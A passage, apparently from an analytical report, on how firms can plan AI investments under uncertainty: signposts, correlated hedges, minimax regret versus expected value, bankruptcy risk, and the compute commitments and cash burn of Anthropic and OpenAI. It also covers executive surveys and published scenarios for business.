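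Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The basic model has no competitors, so waiting never loses money, whereas the software firm loses $30 million if it waits and progress is rapid. In the model, easily upgraded systems cost nothing extra, though in practice they often do. Even so, every firm should estimate *ρ* before it deploys a system, by asking how much of next year's progress the system could use without another expensive rebuild.

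### Adaptive plans and signposts

An adaptive plan combines action now with prepared next steps and signposts that show when to take them. Water managers have used such plans for years. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes the plan that protects the Netherlands from floods and water shortages. In their view, a signpost should be measurable, timely and reliable, convince the people who have to act on it, and fit the way their organisation makes decisions.

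The software firm could use these three.

| Measure | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 40 new programming tasks, each four to eight hours' work for an engineer, that agents finish without help (tested every quarter) | At least 60% in two successive quarters | The board decides within a month whether to convert a second product line |
| Share of customers who renew their contracts for the converted product line | 10 percentage points below the firm's other products for two successive quarters | The firm stops expanding and lets its short computing contracts run out |
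| Cost of AI per finished task | Up by 50% within six months | The firm moves a third of the work to a second supplier that it has already tested |

Some actions are more automatic than others. Staff can move some work to another supplier without a meeting, because the move is cheap and easy to reverse. Converting a product line is expensive and hard to reverse, so when the signpost appears, the board must decide whether to go ahead.

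Requiring two successive results reduces false alarms, but it also makes the firm more likely to miss a real change. If agents can do half of such tasks, they will complete at least 60% of a sample of 40 about 13% of the time, but will do so twice in a row only about 2% of the time. If they can do 65% of the tasks, they will reach the 60% threshold in one sample about 80% of the time, but twice in a row only about 64% of the time.

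A signpost also has to leave enough time to act. Haasnoot and colleagues start from the point at which the current plan will stop working and subtract the time needed to put the next step in place. Suppose the firm must have converted its second product line by the time agents can do 86% of the tasks. The second test takes three months, the board's decision one month and the conversion nine months, which is 13 months in total. If the share of tasks agents can do rises by two percentage points a month, it will rise by 26 points in that time, so a threshold of 60% is just early enough. At OpenAI, a similar share rose by about three points a month between March and October. At that rate, the firm would need a threshold of 47%.

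Some signposts track outside conditions, and others track how well the plan is working. The Dutch planners watch the global sea level because it gives an earlier and clearer signal than measurements along their own coast. They also count how often their storm barriers close, which is closer to what decision-makers care about. For the software firm, public AI tests could give an early warning, but managers may not act until their own customers start to leave. By watching both, the firm can prepare early and then check whether it needs to act.

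A signpost can also lead to more research. When Dutch experts saw signs that the sea might rise faster than their scenarios assumed, the government commissioned studies before changing its plan. That was sensible for a threat that develops over decades, but AI can change much faster than the sea level, and sudden changes may give no useful signal. Some people in the Dutch programme doubted that they needed signposts, because they already updated their plans every six years. A firm that reviews its AI plan only in the annual budget makes a similar mistake by relying on a fixed schedule.

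### When hedges fail together

A hedge is a measure that limits the damage if something goes wrong. The software firm might have three hedges: a second AI supplier, customers in several industries, and a bank that has agreed to lend it money in an emergency. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same year once in a thousand years on average.

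But a crash in AI investment could affect all three hedges. Suppose a crash has a 5% chance of happening each year, and each hedge fails 80% of the time in a crash and about 6% of the time otherwise. Each hedge still fails in about one year in ten, so a manager who checked them one at a time would notice nothing unusual. Yet the chance that all three fail together is about 2.6% a year, 26 times as high as if they failed independently.

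The technology publisher O'Reilly describes such a crash, in which investors lose confidence that OpenAI can pay for all the data centre capacity it has ordered, and OpenAI's failure brings down other data centre projects, many of which depend on debt. O'Reilly considered this the most likely way for an AI bubble to burst, but gave no probability. The software firm's suppliers might then raise prices or close, its customers in the technology industry might cut their budgets, and banks might lend less to everyone.

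The revised staged plan passed in all 12 futures because none of them contained this combination. Its worst loss was $18 million. If finding a new supplier in a hurry and replacing the bank's credit cost another $25 million, the firm would lose $43 million, more than twice its limit.

Credit can become more expensive even without a crash. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, studied US corporate bonds from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI paid more to borrow than similar firms, by almost 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Other researchers found that such firms' share prices rose. Gandhi and colleagues explain both findings by arguing that AI gives these firms a real option to reorganise their work. Nobody knows what this will cost or whether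 it will succeed, so both very good and very bad results become more likely. Shareholders gain from the good results, while lenders mainly bear the bad ones.

The average effect was small, about $80,000 a year on $100 million of debt. It was larger for financially weak firms, which are also the most likely to need emergency credit. A firm should therefore not assume that it can expand later by borrowing on today's terms, or that lenders will consider it safer because it has options.

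Managers can test a hedge by asking whether the event they fear would also make the hedge fail. By this test, cash in the bank is safer than a promise of credit, and a model that the firm can run on its own computers is safer than a second supplier that depends on the same investors as the first. The safer hedges cost more in normal years, which is why firms often choose the weaker ones.

### Objections to robust plans

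A robust plan need not be cautious, though a common objection is that such plans are timid. If progress is rapid, the staged plan earns three-quarters as much as full commitment, and if progress is slow, it loses only a quarter as much. The climate review does find that maximin often leads to overly conservative decisions, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from too much caution is hard to see because nobody can count the innovations people never tried. Minimax regret, however, counts missed gains as well as losses, which is why waiting does so badly by that rule.

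The objection is stronger for a large company that makes many separate decisions of this size. Its good and bad results will partly cancel out, so it should usually choose by expected value. If the optimistic forecaster is right, a company that invests in stages every time gives up an average of $5.5 million per decision. A company that makes the decision once, and would struggle to survive a $40 million loss, has more reason to accept that cost.

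Another objection is that delaying even part of an investment has a cost. The staged plan earns $90 million under rapid progress only if the firm can expand quickly. If shortages of chips or skilled staff reduce those earnings to less than $80 million, the plan's largest regret exceeds $40 million and commitment becomes the better choice by minimax regret. A firm that plans to expand later should therefore make sure it can, perhaps by reserving computing capacity or training more people than the first stage needs.

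The most serious objection to minimax regret is that the plan it selects can depend on which futures are included. Suppose someone adds a future of explosive progress, in which committing earns $200 million, investing in stages earns $140 million and waiting loses $60 million. The staged plan's largest regret rises to $60 million, while committing's stays at $40 million. Committing then becomes the minimax regret choice, even if explosive progress is extremely unlikely.

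A firm can't fully prevent people from choosing futures that suit a favourite plan, but it can make this harder. Managers can search old board minutes and company announcements for the unstated assumptions that Ramirez and colleagues want scenarios to challenge. Someone who did not write the plan can also look for a plausible future that would reverse the decision. If they find one, the firm should estimate how likely that future would have to be to change the decision. Expected value also depends on which futures the firm includes, because leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

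### A small chance of ruin

Suppose the optimistic forecaster adds a 1% chance of a crash in AI investment and scales down the other probabilities to make room. In a crash, committing bankrupts the firm and costs its owners $300 million, investing in stages loses $40 million, and waiting loses $5 million. The methods treat this possibility very differently.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Commit, by 39.6 to 36.7 |
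| Minimax regret | Invest in stages, however unlikely the crash is |
| Maximin | Wait, however unlikely the crash is |
| Value of information | It is worth up to $2.95 million to learn whether the crash is coming |
| Robust decision making | Shows which conditions would bankrupt the firm, so that it can revise or reject the plan |
| Real options | Limit the loss if the firm can still stop when the crash comes |
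| Adaptive plan | Helps only if a signpost gives enough warning |

Maximin's result is hard to defend because the firm would wait over a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, even though waiting has a negative expected value on both forecasts. Expected value has the opposite problem of depending too much on the exact probability. Committing is the best plan until the chance of a crash reaches about 2.1%, and no forecaster has a record good enough to show whether the true chance is 1% or 3%.

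Averaging payoffs also counts bankruptcy as just another loss, although a bankrupt firm cannot make up for it with later successes. A firm that accepts a 1% risk of bankruptcy every year has a 26% chance of going bankrupt within 30 years. One remedy is to give more weight to losses that would use up most of what the firm has. The firm can do this by comparing the average logarithm of its final worth under each plan instead of the average payoff. By this measure, if the firm is worth $310 million, committing is best when there is no chance of the crash, but investing in stages is best when the chance is 1%.

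Lempert and Collins (2007) compared these approaches in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, using a simple model of a lake that suddenly becomes choked with algae if pollution passes an unknown level. They found robust strategies preferable to maximising expected value under some conditions, including deep uncertainty about a possible catastrophe. A firm with large debts is in a similar position if it does not know how big a loss would make its lenders withdraw.

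The software firm could set a limit on the risk of bankruptcy, reject any plan that clearly exceeds it, and compare the remaining plans by expected value. The limit cannot be zero, since every plan, including doing nothing, carries some risk of bankruptcy. If the limit were one in a thousand a year, the firm would have to reject full commitment as it stands. It could still consider committing with less borrowed money, if that would let it survive a crash.

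## What are firms doing about this uncertainty?

AI developers are committing to years of spending on computing capacity before they know how much customers will buy. Many customers have kept the right to leave at short notice, so the developers and whoever finances them bear most of the risk that demand falls short.

### Developers order before they know demand

Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so firms must commit to compute before they know what their revenue will be. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and that if this continued, the company could justify buying $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Fortune, 2026). Fivefold annual growth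 would also bankrupt the company, because over two years it would turn $10 billion of revenue into $250 billion, while tenfold growth would turn it into $1 trillion.

Amodei therefore chose to buy less compute than the trend implied, which also has drawbacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic has consistently had less compute than its customers wanted. When demand exceeds the capacity Anthropic ordered 12 to 18 months earlier, the company rents more at short notice, at a higher price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put this short-term compute at $5.0 billion in a single quarter.

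Anthropic has since ordered far more. Its minimum purchase commitments, not counting equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public, the company had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases. Some run until 2045, and $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Other published totals go as low as $518 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the totals use different dates and definitions, and that some include spending that may never happen.

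Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from charges based on use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. That was less than its revenue for that quarter, and about one twenty-fifth of what it had promised its suppliers.

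Some of Anthropic's contracts are easier to leave than others. About 80% of the $518 billion in an earlier draft of its filing could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic spends less with Google or Amazon than it agreed to, it must pay the difference. The main exception is a contract with SpaceXAI that costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic could therefore leave if demand is weak, but SpaceXAI could also withdraw when demand is strong and replacements are expensive.

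OpenAI has been more willing to buy capacity ahead of demand. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity for demand it could not foresee. OpenAI has also repeatedly underestimated its cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds the cash coming in. The table combines forecasts from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025), a later Decoder article, and Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

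| Date of forecast | Cash burn in 2026 | Cash burn in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion |
| Early 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion |

In the third quarter of 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $30 billion in 2026, and it now expects $35 billion, so weak revenue does not explain the errors. A company's forecast of its own spending is partly a plan, and OpenAI kept changing its plan. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company's target for spending on compute by 2030 rose by 43% between February and July. An outsider who had predicted OpenAI's revenue perfectly would still have badly underestimated how much money it needed.

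OpenAI's July projections leave little room for error. *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Tom's Hardware) reports that from 2026 to 2030 the company expects revenue of $840 billion, compute costs of $856 billion and other costs of $262 billion, a shortfall of $278 billion. If revenue were 10% lower and costs did not change, the shortfall would be 30% larger, at $362 billion. OpenAI's projections come from a presentation to investors that journalists saw. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from a securities filing, and a company that misleads investors in one is legally liable.

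### If demand comes a year late

Suppose a developer has $60 billion in cash and expects revenue of $100 billion next year and $200 billion a year after that. It signs fixed contracts for the compute it would need. The table shows the outcomes, in billions of dollars, if demand arrives on time and if it arrives a year late. All the numbers are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
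| Fixed compute bill | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Revenue, demand on time | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Cash at year's end, demand on time | 80 | 140 | 200 |
| Revenue, demand a year late | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Cash at year's end, demand a year late | 30 | −10 | 50 |

If demand is late, the developer runs out of money about nine months into the second year, three months before its revenue doubles. It predicted the size of the market correctly but expected the demand a year too early. A $10 billion loan would save it, but it would have to ask for one when its revenue was half what it had told lenders to expect. If it could instead cancel half of the second year's compute, it would end that year with $50 billion.

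Some of Anthropic's financing would become more expensive if its revenue fell short. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes an agreement that lets Anthropic cover lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. Broadcom has also guaranteed part of a separate deal and could lose up to about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that such guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

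Anthropic has much more cash than the invented developer, so a year's delay now would hurt it but not bankrupt it. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It expected to receive another $84.6 billion from selling shares, and the share price turned out higher than that estimate assumed. A year of revenue at the third-quarter level would be about $68 billion, almost enough to cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due. Costs other than compute were roughly $31 billion a year, which Anthropic could pay from its cash.

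A longer delay, after more of the capacity has arrived, would be much more dangerous. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest contracts will cost about $103 billion a year on average. If revenue were still $68 billion, the company would lose about $66 billion a year, and its cash would last a little over three years. Ending the SpaceXAI contract would cut the loss by more than half. The estimate is rough because it spreads most of the payments evenly over time and leaves out several smaller contracts. Anthropic could use idle chips for research, which already takes about two-thirds of its compute, but that would not bring in the revenue to pay for them.

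Slower growth is a realistic possibility. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and then rose 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow slightly less than fivefold a year. Amodei said that growth at about that pace would bankrupt a company that had planned its purchases around tenfold growth. In its filing, Anthropic also tells investors to expect slower growth over time.

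### What firms that use AI expect and do

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 10,000 executives in 2024. *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) reports that 54% expected AI to displace many existing jobs and 24% expected it to create many new ones. About 45% expected higher profit margins, but only 12% expected higher wages. These answers are about the whole economy, so they do not show what executives planned for their own staff. The survey also predates most of the progress in AI agents.

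A separate survey asked chief strategy officers which trends would most affect their business over the next five years. Of the respondents, 72% included the commercialisation of AI and other new technology among their choices, while only 24% included talent shortages and workforce changes. If their budgets follow the same priorities, many firms will buy AI systems faster than they prepare people to use them.

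Firms' actions are a better guide than their expectations, and the clearest evidence is about spending. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months, then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Walmart introduced similar caps. A senior Uber executive doubted that the extra use was producing features that customers valued. A cap keeps an experiment from becoming an open-ended expense, but it can also limit the staff who get the most from AI.

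Customers have mostly avoided long contracts, as Anthropic's revenue shows. Anthropic now offers lower prices to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. Suppose a firm that spends $10 million a year on AI gets a 20% discount for committing to spend at least $8 million a year. It saves $2 million in the first year. If a new model then makes each task 40% cheaper, about the reduction Anthropic announced for Claude Opus 5.5, the same work would cost $6 million without the contract. The firm still has to pay $8 million, and the extra $2 million cancels out its first-year saving unless it has more work for AI to do.

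Few firms seem to have spread their spending across many suppliers. Observer cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on language models through programming interfaces, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and based the estimate partly on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Market shares also don't measure how many firms have a second supplier ready. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wants to reduce and eventually eliminate what Microsoft pays Anthropic, but in November Microsoft was among the companies that bought Anthropic shares in a private sale.

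The evidence on hiring and training is thinner. The World Economic Forum cites a LinkedIn estimate that demand for AI literacy skills rose by 70% between 2024 and 2025. This suggests employers want people who can already use AI, but it does not measure how many workers they have trained themselves. The displacement that most executives expected has not yet reduced total US job openings.

### Scenarios for business

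The World Economic Forum bases its four scenarios for 2030 on how fast AI advances and how many workers have the skills to use it.

| | Many workers are ready | Few workers are ready |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances exponentially | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| AI advances incrementally | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The second question is useful because an employer can partly influence the answer. But neither the grid nor the British government's scenarios treat slow adoption of very capable AI as a separate case. O'Reilly suggests a different pair of questions for AI and jobs: how quickly AI becomes able to replace human work, and how quickly firms adopt it. A grid based on these questions would include the missing case, but it would not distinguish a firm with well-trained staff from one without.

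The World Economic Forum also links the pace of AI progress to how well investors do. In both of its slower futures, AI companies lose value in the mid-2020s, and in Co-Pilot Economy funding for the leading developers runs out. In November 2026, however, Anthropic completed the largest public share offering on record. A crash could still happen, even while AI is improving quickly, but a firm that used only these four futures would not test its plan against that combination.

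Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out*, written for chief executives in September 2026, describes four scenarios without arranging them along axes: AI keeps improving very fast, a catastrophe happens, politicians turn against AI, or AI advances while companies take a long time to connect it to their systems. The scenarios can overlap, since a catastrophe could cause the political reaction and both could happen during rapid progress. Axios gives no probabilities, but its columnist mainly assumes continued rapid improvement and also expects something "big and bad" within 18 months, most likely a cyberattack or an engineered virus.

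Axios mainly adds accidents and political backlash to the World Economic Forum's January scenarios. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), published by the Wharton business school, also begins with recent security incidents, including the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face. Business leaders who planned only with the January scenarios would have had none built around such an event.

Axios gives chief executives the same advice for every future: they should learn about AI themselves, explain to staff how the company uses it, and set rules for its use in each division. These steps are inexpensive and would help after an accident. But Axios does not discuss how much to invest, how long contracts should last, or what to do if a supplier fails.

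### Two "no-regret" moves

The World Economic Forum recommends nine moves as potentially "no-regret" in any of its scenarios, including running small experiments, investing in data, planning for future skills and forming partnerships. "No-regret" can mean that a move is worth its cost in every scenario, or that no other move would have been better in any of them, a standard very few investments could meet.

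One recommendation is to start with small, low-risk experiments and expand what works. A firm would regret this most in Supercharged Progress, where the World Economic Forum itself warns of a "winner-takes-all" dynamic, because a competitor might have taken its customers by the time the experiments succeeded. Small experiments could still be worth running in all four futures, since they limit losses if AI disappoints and teach the firm something if AI does well. They meet the first standard but not the second, much like the software firm's staged plan.

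Another of the World Economic Forum's "no-regret" recommendations is to invest in collaboration between people and AI and in workflows built around agents. But by the Forum's own descriptions, a firm could regret these investments in two of the four futures. In The Age of Displacement, opportunities for people and AI to complement each other are disappearing by 2030, so a firm could regret investing in collaboration. In Stalled Progress, one of the main risks is committing too much to AI while returns diminish, so a firm could regret investing in agent workflows.

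How quickly an investment pays for itself matters more than its label. Suppose a firm spends $5,000 each on training 400 employees to work with agents, and each then produces an extra $3,000 a year. The firm recovers the $2 million cost after 20 months. If agents can do the whole job alone after 12 months, the firm loses $800,000, unless the training also taught something that remains useful.

### Who gains from the advice

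Many people who publish AI forecasts also sell something whose value depends on them. The consultancy EY offers four scenarios in *Unlocking Possibilities*, and The Information ran them as "Partner Content" under the title *Four AI Futures for Enterprise Tech*. A consultancy that earns money from AI projects has little reason to describe a future in which its clients should wait. Contributors to the World Economic Forum's paper included staff of Pearson, Udemy and Cornerstone OnDemand, which sell training or training software, and several of the paper's nine moves involve training. Training may still be good advice, but the paper advises firms to invest in AI architecture even in Stalled Progress, a scenario in which it expects disappointing returns.

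AI developers have the largest stake in the forecasts they make. Anthropic told potential investors that the supply of compute, more than demand, would limit the growth of advanced AI. That claim is also the best justification for its enormous compute orders. In December 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested that some AI companies were taking too much risk with their spending (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending*, 2025). Anthropic was competing with those companies for capital at the time. Such statements can still be sincere and correct, and a buyer can give them more weight when the company has staked its own money on them. The buyer should also check what the company would have to pay under its contracts if it is wrong.

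Neither the World Economic Forum nor Axios offers evidence that firms which follow its advice do better than similar firms that don't. Anthropic and OpenAI allow a rough comparison of cautious and aggressive buying. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and OpenAI one of about $13.5 billion. Anthropic then raised more than $100 billion from investors, while OpenAI, according to Dina, was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people, many free of charge, so their finances would differ even if they had bought compute the same way. Most of Anthropic's commitments also fall due after 2027, and it made many of them after its early caution had already succeeded.
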